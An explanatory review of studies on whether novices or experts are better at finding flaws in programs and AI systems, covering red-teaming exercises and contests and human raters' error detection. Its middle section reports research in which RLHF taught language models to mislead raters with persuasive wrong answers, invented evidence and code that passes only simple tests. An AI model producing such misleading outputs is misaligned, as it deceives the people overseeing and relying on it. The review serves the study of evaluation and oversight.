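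Feitelson also advises against using beginners in studies that require them to understand programs. Ma and colleagues found that only 17% of students at the end of their first year had a consistently workable idea of how Java assigns an object to a variable. Many of the others still did well in their exams, so passing a programming course is weak evidence that a student can find defects in code.

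### Years of experience predict little

"Professional" is a rough label, and years of experience also predict performance only weakly.

Basili and Selby sorted the professionals into three levels, based partly on years of experience and partly on their degrees and their managers' suggestions:

| Level | People | Average experience | Defects found per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 8 | 15.0 years | 5.0 |
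| Intermediate | 11 | 10.9 years | 4.2 |
| Junior | 13 | 6.1 years | 3.9 |

The advanced professionals found significantly more defects than the intermediate or junior professionals. The intermediate and junior professionals did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the intermediate and junior students. Across all 74 participants, years of professional experience had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of defects found, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation between people (the square of the correlation). Experience correlated more strongly with speed, at 0.41, and accounted for about 17% of the variation.

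Sjøberg and Bergersen, who argue for using professionals, report a correlation of around 0.30 between experience and performance in their own studies, which means that experience explains only about 9% of the variance in performance. They add that experience with the specific skill predicts performance better than general experience does.

Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, in *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, combined ten studies with a total of 115 programmers from four companies and three universities. All the programmers wrote code for set problems and then tested it. Programming experience in industry had no apparent effect on the quality of the code or on how much of it they produced. Programming experience at university tended to help, as did familiarity with the testing framework and the editor.

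Dieste and colleagues suspect that routine work doesn't improve people's performance the way deliberate practice does, and that a degree course contains more deliberate practice. That would fit the levelling-off in notice rates. A programmer who overlooks a failure at work often isn't corrected, so they may learn very little about how to check outputs in ten years of doing it.

Students have even outperformed professionals, though at fixing defects rather than finding them. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 third-year students with 42 professionals from two multinational companies in Italy. Both groups had to fix seeded defects in a Java version of Pac-Man without help from AI. The students fixed 55.0% of their defects and the professionals 28.2%.

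The difference in skill is probably much smaller than that. The students had 40 minutes to fix four defects. The professionals had 45 minutes to fix the same four, followed by two more, and they received three messages during that time asking how much they had left to do. The students fixed an average of 2.2 defects and the professionals 1.7. If all the professionals' fixes were among the first four defects, they fixed 42% of those, which is much closer to the students' 55%.

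The students had also attended two training sessions in fixing defects and were in the fifth session of their own study, while the professionals were in their first. Both groups received reports describing each defect, so the experiment did not test whether students are better at finding defects.

The differences between the three offices are perhaps more informative. Professionals did significantly worse than the students at the two offices where they averaged 6.7 and 10.1 years of experience. At the third office, where they averaged 2.5 years, they did not differ significantly from the students. That office also had the largest share of people with a master's degree in computing, 5 out of 11. Dieste and colleagues would predict this pattern, but with only 11 people in that office, it could easily have another cause.

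Skill varies widely among both students and professionals, and the two ranges overlap, so a small convenience sample of good students will sometimes beat one of weaker professionals. Sjøberg and Bergersen recommend judging skill by a pretest (a short task, similar to those in the experiment, that everyone does beforehand) rather than by years of experience or job title. An AI team could do the same by giving applicants a few outputs with known flaws and hiring the people who find them, whether or not they are students. Like other tests with seeded defects, this one couldn't show who will find flaws that nobody has thought of.

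### Testers don't know how much they missed

A team that can't count the flaws in a system might ask its testers how many they think are left. After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what percentage of the program's defects they thought they had found. On average, the professionals estimated 75% but had found 50%.

The estimates had some value. People who had found more tended to give higher figures (a correlation of 0.57), though this depended heavily on the technique. The correlation between estimated and actual success was 0.79 for code reading and 0.57 for white-box testing, but there was no significant correlation for black-box testing. With 32 people, a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but nobody could have used the black-box estimates to decide which programs needed more testing.

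A plausible reason is that code readers work through the whole program and know which parts they didn't understand, while black-box testers see only the outputs for the inputs they chose. Most red-teamers also see only outputs, and they don't even have a complete specification to check for inputs they have missed.

The professionals also misjudged the techniques. They preferred black-box testing because they felt it was the most effective, although they had just found more defects by reading code.

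Students make similar mistakes about which testing technique works best for them. In *On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness*, Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2020) had 32 final-year students in Madrid use code reading, black-box testing and white-box testing on three programs with seven seeded defects each. Of the 23 students who later said which technique had found them the most defects, 11 were wrong. The 12 correct answers are only slightly more than the eight or so that random guessing would produce.

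For the 11 students who chose wrongly, the technique they named had found an average of 31 percentage points fewer defects than their best one. Averaged over all 23 students, the loss was about 15 points, so a company that let each of them use the technique they thought most effective would miss roughly one more defect in every seven.

However, students could only guess how well their own tests had worked when they used the two testing techniques. They wrote tests but then ran a set that the researchers had prepared, and the researchers ran the students' tests separately to see which defects they exposed. Vegas and colleagues did this because students sometimes didn't report failures that their tests had triggered, and the researchers wanted to measure that separately. Students' judgments about code reading, where they knew exactly what they had reported, were somewhat more accurate, though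 the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

When Vegas and colleagues repeated the experiment with more questions, the students again judged poorly which technique had worked. Their judgments did not seem to depend on which technique they liked best or found least complicated. They appeared to rely on how well they thought they had applied each technique, and they blamed poor results on their own performance rather than on the technique.

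## Prompting an AI system until it fails: students, the public and specialists

The zero counter has only a few kinds of input to test, but a tester can type anything into a shopping chatbot. Equivalence partitioning works when a program treats every member of a class alike, but a language model often doesn't. It may answer a question about a charger correctly for one laptop and wrongly for another, or change its answer when the customer rewords the question, and no specification lists which wordings matter.

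Code coverage doesn't help much either. A language model runs much the same code whatever the user types, so a single greeting would run nearly every statement. Red-teamers use "coverage" to mean a complete view of the ways a system can cause harm, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes as their main goal. In practice, they list types of harm or attack and check which ones people have tried. Some methods, such as STAR, use structured instructions to spread people across the list. Even after people have tried every item, the number of flaws under each one is still unknown.

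An AI system's outputs also vary between runs, whereas the zero counter gives the same wrong answer every time a student runs it on [0, 4, 6]. Suppose a question about medicines gets a dangerous answer one time in ten. A red-teamer who asks it once will probably see a good answer and move on, and would have to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one.

Finally, red-teamers from outside the company almost always have only black-box access, which means they type messages and read replies. They therefore have little use for reading code, the skill in which Basili and Selby's professionals were furthest ahead of students.

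### Seventy-one students and a shopping assistant

In February 2026, 71 students taking a course at a US university tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail. Park, Barreto and colleagues had built the assistant on Google's Gemini 2.5 model for their study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). Forty students were undergraduates and the rest were master's or doctoral students. Most had never done red-teaming, but almost two thirds were studying computer science, AI or software engineering, so they knew more about computing than most of the public.

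The researchers first showed the students the interface, one or two example attacks, and a list of eight types of failure, such as unsafe recommendations, invented product details and ignoring a customer's budget. Each student then had 12 minutes to find as many failures as possible without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half started with AI help. The students chose their own products and types of failure, and were supposed to write a report on each conversation.

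The AI help consisted of three tools. The first suggested messages to send to the assistant. The second analyzed the finished conversation, classified any failure it found, and rated how serious it was. The third drafted the report. Students could change or ignore anything the tools produced.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attempts | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
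| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 of 71 | 32 of 71 |
| Student time per success | 77 minutes | 17 minutes |

The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% is statistically significant, but the help did not benefit everyone. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 did not succeed in either condition. One student failed in all 21 attempts, while another succeeded in two of three unaided attempts.

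This pattern could have arisen even if all the students were equally skilled, because each made only three or four unaided attempts and successes were rare. If every student had had the same 4.4% chance of success on each attempt, about 61 of the 71 would have found nothing without help, and 62 actually found nothing. With AI help, equal chances would have left about 34 students with nothing, fairly close to the actual 39. Students may well have differed in skill, but 12 minutes was too short to show it.

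Some students sent ordinary shopping requests, such as one for a gift under $50, with no sign of trying to cause a failure. They seem to have been doing happy path testing, a habit that Bijlsma and colleagues found among first-years.

### What the AI help changed

An attempt counted as successful if the student concluded in writing that the assistant had failed, even if the student had mistaken a good answer for a bad one. Flaws that students provoked but overlooked did not count. The success rate therefore depends on how often students provoked flaws, noticed them and raised false alarms, and the AI tools could have affected all three.

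The tool's suggestions seem to explain only part of the rise, because students also did better with the messages they wrote themselves. These succeeded 12.9% of the time when the tools were available and 4.4% of the time when they weren't. The suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, and 24 students said the tool gave them ideas they might not otherwise have had.

Park and colleagues think the students may have learned from the suggestions, and some students said they did. But the second tool also checked the replies to these messages. It may have flagged real failures the students would have overlooked, or led them to count harmless replies as failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better attacks from that of changed judgments, and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Until someone does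 that, it is unclear how much of the increase consists of real flaws.

Some of the reported failures may have been false alarms. The checking tool reported a failure in 275 of 310 attempts (89%). Either the assistant failed almost constantly or the tool was far too sensitive, as several students complained. Yet the students recorded the same type of failure as the tool in 264 of those 275 cases (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted that, with the AI's help, they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

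These figures are hard to reconcile with the success rate. The students recorded the tool's type of failure for 264 attempts, but their written conclusions counted only 51 attempts as successful. Perhaps many students left the tool's label in place even when they thought the assistant had behaved well. If so, the 96% partly reflects how rarely students changed the label, and a company that counted labels would get about five times as many failures as one that counted conclusions.

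The help also led individual students to try more approaches, raising the average from 2.5 to 3.3 per student, and more product categories, from 2.5 to 3.1. As a group, however, the students had already tried every approach on the researchers' list without help. Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, for example because their own messages began to resemble the suggestions.

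Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for an online marketplace. The practitioners wanted to know what the students had tested as well as what they had found. They also wanted to know whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the assistant, which is harder than with an ordinary program. If an attack works only one time in ten, a single failed repeat is weak evidence that the fix worked.

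### Why 4% here is not 4% there

The students' 4.0% can't be compared with the 4% from the first-years in Yucatán, which is the share of seeded defects they reported. The students' figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, and all 11 unaided successes could have come from the same flaw.

The study also had no expert group, so we can't tell from the students' 4.0% success rate whether they did badly. Specialists might have succeeded in 5% of attempts against this assistant, or in half of them.

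Success rates from other exercises don't fill that gap, because they depend so much on the task. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped spent up to 45 minutes each trying to get harmful output from a language model. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts (63%). But their attempts averaged 6.7 exchanges, while most of the students' attempts were single messages.

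Gray Swan (2025) reported about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) from a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. The unaided students had a higher success rate in their 12-minute class exercise, but this doesn't show that they were better at red-teaming. They could choose any kind of failure and judged their own success, whereas the contestants had to produce specific harmful behaviours and could try as often as they liked.

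### Large gaps in open contests

Contests are better at showing differences between people, because they give everyone the same challenges and check automatically who has solved them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of data from Crucible, a free website with challenges in attacking AI systems. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges involving language models.

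Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but the success rate was 48.79% if all of a user's attempts at one challenge count as a single try. Most of the difference comes from persistence, since a user who fails 49 times and then succeeds has a 2% success rate by the first measure and 100% by the second. The hardest challenge also lowers the first figure, because it attracted more than a quarter of all attempts and only 0.03% of those succeeded.

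A few users also dominate the count of attempts. The median user made 18, while the most active made 37,698. A company that wants to know how likely an outsider is to eventually break its system can learn far more from the share of users who succeed than from the share of messages that do.

On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. Some of them may not have tried very hard, since the median user attempted only two.

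Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried with a program sending at least some of the messages, compared with 47.6% of those they tried entirely by hand. A novice might not gain those 22 percentage points by automating, because users chose their own approach, and people who can write such a program probably know more about AI systems to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also counted a challenge as automated if the user had used a program at any stage, so some of those successes may have come from messages written by hand.

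In a ten-day contest in September 2025, the gap between participants depended heavily on how hard the task was. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 213 of the 217 active participants (98%) solved the easiest of the 11 challenges, but only 74 (34%) solved the hardest.

The 98% is less impressive than it looks because it covers only "active" participants, meaning those who had solved at least one challenge. Another 287 people registered and solved nothing, though many of them may never have started. Measured against all 504 registrants, the 98% becomes 42% and the 34% becomes 15%. The 34% also counts 47 active participants who never opened the hardest challenge. Of those who opened it, 44% solved it.

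Even so, the participants' results differed sharply. Of the 124 who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the hardest one, compared with only one of the other 93.

Results on the easiest challenge could not have separated a specialist from a beginner who had solved anything. This is the reverse of the floor effect in Yucatán. A comparison on that task would show no difference, which might suggest that beginners are good enough. They might be for flaws that are easy to provoke, but a company worried about a determined attacker would need people who can solve the last challenge, which most participants couldn't do.

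Neither contest shows that those people are experts in any other sense, because both analyses group participants by what they solved or how they worked, rather than by their training or jobs. A student who had played with chatbots for years could easily have been among the 74.

At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, the organisers let 2,244 people spend 50 minutes each trying to solve up to 21 challenges in 2023. Of these people, 220 were community college students. The winner was a student, but he was studying computer science at Stanford with a focus on AI, so he is a poor example of a novice. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives no separate results for the community college students.

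Separate results would have been hard to interpret anyway. The data did not identify which company's model had produced each reply, according to a summary of the organisers' report reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some of the eight models had little safety training, while others had extra layers of protection, so a group could have done well just by getting the less protected models. The event is now mainly of historical interest, as the first large public exercise of its kind.

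### What people without training bring

Two studies from 2025 bear on the view of Schwartz and colleagues that the public complements specialists.

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, held two-hour workshops for 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The teenagers tried to "break" an image generator, an image search and the suggestions in a search bar. Breaking a system meant getting it to produce something they thought was incorrect, something they disagreed with, or something that could harm people. They logged what they typed and what came back. After a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI, they tried again, and then used a tool for comparing images from two prompts.

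The teenagers drew on their hobbies, their social identities and their knowledge of fast-moving trends. An adult specialist may know none of these things, and would then not think to ask about a new trend or recognise a wrong answer about it. Subject knowledge can therefore help testers reveal flaws as well as notice them, because people ask about what they know.

Solyst and colleagues did not have specialists examine the same systems, so the study can't show that specialists would have missed what the teenagers found. Most of the teenagers had some computing experience, and the researchers recruited partly through after-school science and technology programmes. Teenagers with no interest in technology might have contributed less or found different things.

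In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 adults used a purpose-built website over three weeks to look for harms and biases in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They could compare images side by side, see what others had found, and discuss and check one another's reports. Ten people who work on generative AI in industry then looked at the results, found them insightful and could imagine using such reports in their own evaluations.

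That is good evidence that the reports were useful, but weaker evidence that they were new. Deng and colleagues cite several earlier studies for the claim that users find biases that expert auditors miss. In one of them, people with disabilities looked at AI-generated images and pointed out that disabled people mostly appeared in wheelchairs and looked sad or lonely. A specialist without a disability might easily miss the pattern. But the absence of a problem from specialists' reports would show that they lack something users have only if they had looked for it and missed it, and they may never have looked.

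People also don't automatically draw on their own experience when testing. Before building the website, Deng and colleagues watched 11 adults aged 18 to 80 test an image generator, which ten of them had never done before. Participants often found harmful images once they thought about their own lives, such as places they had lived or jobs they knew well, but nearly all of them did so only after the researchers told them to think about their lives. A company that recruits people for their varied experience may therefore get much less use of that experience than it expects, depending on how it words the instructions.

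### No direct comparison

To find out how much worse or different novices are than experts, researchers would have to give both groups the same AI system, instructions and amount of time. Judges who didn't know which group had produced each conversation would then count the distinct flaws. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gave both groups the same system and the same time, but two exercises from late 2024 come fairly close.

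Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised the first. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies met in person to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models, and more than 300 members of the public took part online. The experts had half a day and produced 1,335 successes, which is about 25 each if all 54 took part, though IMDA says about 30. The online phase ran from 9 to 20 December, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, but the executive summary gives no separate result for the online group.

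IMDA had told the experts to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models, and 86.1% of their successes took only one exchange. So happy path testing, which finds little in a program with a few well-hidden defects, can find plenty in a language model if the flaw is common in everyday use. The experts' knowledge of local stereotypes and languages probably helped them more than any skill in attacking AI. Of their successes, 69.4% were in regional languages, where the models' safeguards may be weaker. Many members of the public have the same knowledge, so it is especially unfortunate that the online results are missing.

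The second exercise is the NIST pilot with the television, meal and travel chatbots. Ordinary users tried the same applications as the red-teamers, and NIST turned the annotators' judgments of both groups' conversations into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. On the question of whether the chatbot had broken its rules, its example results were:

| | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
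|---|---|---|
| Television guide | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Travel adviser | 3.87 | 3.42 |

The red-teamers' conversations scored higher for all three applications, but NIST had told them to break the rules and had told the ordinary users to get information, plan a meal or plan a trip. The same people might have produced a similar gap if they had done both tasks. The red-teamers were also not a group of experts, since the exercise was open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that 457 people enrolled.

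The organisers then chose the red team for a later in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. This is much like the pretest Sjøberg and Bergersen recommend, but it works only if people make enough attempts for skill to outweigh luck. A company that picked its red team from the nine students who broke the shopping assistant unaided would have had little reason to expect them to do better than the other 62.

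## Noticing errors in AI outputs

People who rate AI outputs have to notice flaws, but they don't have to write tests that expose them. The first-year students in Yucatán struggled with both. Their tests left most defects unexposed, and they overlooked about three quarters of the failures that did appear on their screens, even with the specification to check against.

Prose from a language model is usually harder to check than the output of a small program. The zero counter returns a single number, which anyone who has worked out the right number can check. A chatbot's answer about a medicine might contain twenty statements that each need checking, and a wrong one may look just like the others. For example, doctors prescribe methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and daily doses can be fatal. But "take one dose a day" reads as smoothly as "take one dose a week", and the sentences around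 it can be the same.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The study describes how people miss errors, but not how often they do.

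### Forty-five raters against the clock

The best-known measurement comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the original model so that its outputs score well. If raters tend to approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training can reward such answers.

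For a reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelance site Upwork. Each rater saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Few people can read that much in three minutes, so the raters had to search for the relevant part.

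Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could write their own tests and run the program.

Raters judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made raters much more likely to accept wrong answers:

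| Wrong answers that raters accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rise of 24.1 percentage points in the first row means that readers went from catching 59% of wrong answers to catching 35%. The rise of 18.3 points in the last row means that students went from 70% to 52%. When right answers are included, the readers in the first row misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's outputs, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

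Less effort doesn't explain the drop. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

After training, the model's arguments in the reading task were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which raters could spot without looking at the passage. After training, one rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

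In the programming task, students missed some errors because their tests did not reveal them. A pilot had shown that the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, much like the happy path testers described earlier. Wen and colleagues therefore designed the training to reward a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. After the training, wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier program passed 58.3%, but the students' tests revealed errors only in the earlier program.

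### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so in 86–88% of cases the model lacked the information it needed to find the right answer. The reward model's input left out the passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

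Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three setups, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the same critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect on programs. Wen's side replies there that many companies cut off long inputs this way, and that real raters can't check long articles in a short time either.

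The critique is convincing about why the arguments became so persuasive. Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but a reward model that can't see the passage is a poor example of it. The critique doesn't change the raters' recorded verdicts, however. Even before the disputed training, raters accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers in the reading task.

Chandna and colleagues also accept the general worry that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports it with a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but on a set of shopping tasks the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. The experiment did not measure whether anyone spotted these problems.

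### About half, for programmers too

The 2024 experiment used small models that newer ones have long surpassed. In recent studies, people noticed errors at rates fairly similar to those in that experiment, though the models had not been trained to make errors persuasive.

In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 people judged 1,592 flawed passages while using one of three versions of a chatbot. Those using the standard version detected and correctly classified 38% of the flaws. Since they correctly classified 78% of the flaws they detected, they must have detected about 49% (0.38 ÷ 0.78). The same calculation gives 49% for the group that had to engage with the material before the chatbot would help, although that group was better at saying what was wrong.

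Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) said they had noticed the flaw in 50% of faulty responses from an ordinary chatbot, and in 40% when the chatbot also asked clarifying questions. The difference was not significant. These figures may be too high, because people can easily believe they noticed something once a researcher asks about it. When participants said they had noticed a flaw, they named it in their request to the chatbot only 72% of the time. When they said they had not noticed one, they agreed with the flawed paragraph 92% of the time.

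Programmers did no better with AI-written code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a series of short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is correct. They had to say whether each assertion was right.

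They recognised 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the right ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

One function takes two lists and returns the items they have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. The faulty assertion goes through the first list, keeps both 1s, and compares [1] with [1, 1], so it reports an error where there is none. Only 10% of the people who saw the assertion realised it was wrong. To catch the mistake, they would have had to try a list with a repeated item, but the assertion looked fine and nothing suggested that test.

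When ten other people thought aloud while doing the task, they mostly used counterexamples to confirm suspicions they already had. They found it easier to judge an assertion when they could compare it with the description piece by piece, for example when the assertion left out a stated requirement.

AI-written comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy. When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, people were more confident than with no comment and less accurate than with a complete one. A fluent explanation can therefore make code, as well as prose, harder to judge.

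Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions predicted accuracy. In the study by McMeekin and colleagues, professionals found many more defects than students, but they were reviewing a program of about 200 lines. The functions in the newer study were a few lines long and came with a description. Experience may help most when people have to work out how a larger program fits together. Nearly everyone in the newer study also had at least a year of programming experience, so it provides little evidence about real beginners.

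When most outputs are sound, a false alarm rate of 26% can mean that most reported errors are false alarms. If 10 of 100 assertions were wrong, reviewers with the rates in this study would report about 5 of the wrong ones and 23 of the 90 right ones, so more than four in five reports would be false alarms. In the experiment, where half of the assertions were wrong, only about a third of the reports were false alarms. The estimate assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, which they may not.

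### Twelve teachers and 26 planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people with more relevant qualifications. They recruited 12 raters from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and teaching experience, to score 12 teaching videos on ten aspects such as accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored each video on their own, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores.

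The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. After they removed doubtful cases, 26 planted errors remained. The raters had been warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't know about the planted errors.

The raters caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught overly generous praise more often (51%) than overly harsh criticism (40%). They also caught larger errors more often, noticing 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

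The 44% includes only clear disagreement, a rating of 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A rater who was suspicious but chose a 3 is counted as having missed the error. Average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for sound scores, so the raters distinguished between the two better than one would conclude from the 44% alone.

The raters revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that people can recognise a bad output without acting on it. That may be true, but these raters had already scored the videos independently, so a rater who thought the AI was wrong would usually be right to keep their own score. The low revision rate would be more worrying if the AI's score stood unless raters overruled it.

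It is hard to say whether students would have done worse at catching the planted errors, because Dong and colleagues didn't test a student group on the same items. They had also deliberately left out errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, so catching the remaining ones didn't require much specialist knowledge.

One real error did require specialist knowledge. A biology video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during a stage called prophase I, but cells copy their DNA before the division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. The raters counted as experts because they had taught, but a biology student who had just revised for an exam might have noticed the error.

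### Calling yourself an expert

Very few studies have people with different training check the same AI outputs. The closest comparisons come from language research, where participants sort or mark up text that was often written by humans.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 women aged 20 to 27 to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Each woman read the same short explanation of the categories and classified 48 comments.

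| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed English language as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowd workers without that skill listed | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The expert label was useless here, and Hartmann suspects this was because the platform's category, "English language", did not make clear that it meant linguistics. A company that pays extra for crowd workers who describe themselves as experts could easily have the same problem.

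The local students did better, although all the crowd workers were native English speakers and almost none of the students were. But with only seven students, the difference was not significant (p = 0.104), and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which probably helped with pronouns. Hartmann had also picked students with good grades. The 12-point lead could come from training, ability, motivation or luck, so the safest conclusion is that known results in a relevant course are a better basis for choosing raters than self-reported background.

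In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students spent a semester learning to identify evaluative language, such as praise or moral judgment, in transcripts of TED talks. A senior linguist then labelled a sample of the same sentences. The students and the linguist agreed moderately on talks about technology, education, philosophy and science, but showed essentially no agreement on psychology talks.

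On the entertainment talks, students agreed with one another more than on most topics but agreed with the senior linguist less than on most, which suggests that agreement is not a reliable sign of quality. Imamovic and colleagues attribute the students' errors partly to their English, fatigue and unfamiliar subject matter. They also treat one linguist's labels as the correct answers, which is open to question for evaluative language because even specialists disagree about the standard.

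People who mark errors in translations also find different ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared separate rounds of human annotation of the same translations. It measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 if two annotators mark exactly the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. The score was 0.51 even when any overlap between two marked passages counted as a match. When a match also required agreement on how serious the error was, the score fell to 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones.

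Almaghout and colleagues did not compare beginners with experienced annotators. But if two careful people find such different errors, a novice who disagrees with one expert hasn't necessarily done badly. A fair test would also measure how often two experts disagree.

Untrained raters can also make the opposite mistake and see too many errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in AI-written hotel summaries, shown beside the original hotel descriptions. In one of two attention checks, the summary described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks.

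When specialists at the travel company reviewed 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported.

Wen's readers probably had much the same difficulty finding a fact in a long text, but they tended to accept wrong answers. The instructions may explain the difference. People choosing between two answers are inclined to agree with a good argument for one of them, while people asked to mark errors feel they should mark something. If so, a company can't assume that hurried raters will err on the side of caution, or even that they will all err in the same direction.

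### Where the gap is large and where it is small

The gap between novices and experts is probably largest when raters can check the output only against what they already know, because novices lack the knowledge experts use to judge it. For example, raters could not have found the meiosis error by studying the video alone, however carefully.

Studies of AI tutors have similar findings. *When LLMs Hallucinate* gave learners incorrect AI feedback on maths problems, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising it as inaccurate. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* describes an experiment in which researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology programmed a chatbot for teaching introductory statistics to make some factual mistakes. The errors affected some learners differently from others. The learners who most need a tutor's explanation are the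 least able to check it, which makes its mistakes especially hard to catch.

Lack of knowledge is only one reason learners miss a chatbot's errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, name three others from earlier research: learners trust the chatbot too much, have too much to think about at once, and want to finish the task in front of them.

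Experience with AI systems may help people notice flaws as well as provoke them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach the right answer after a chatbot had given them a wrong one, and people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to. These findings are correlational. Many students have plenty of experience with AI, while a senior specialist may have very little.

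The gap between novices and experts seems much smaller when raters have everything they need in front of them, as with the short Python functions, because experts do poorly too. Experienced programmers also miss about half of the wrong assertions, and *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which both novices and experts found it difficult to detect errors in AI-written code. Replacing students with professionals for such work would probably help less than giving either group more time, shorter texts or better tests.

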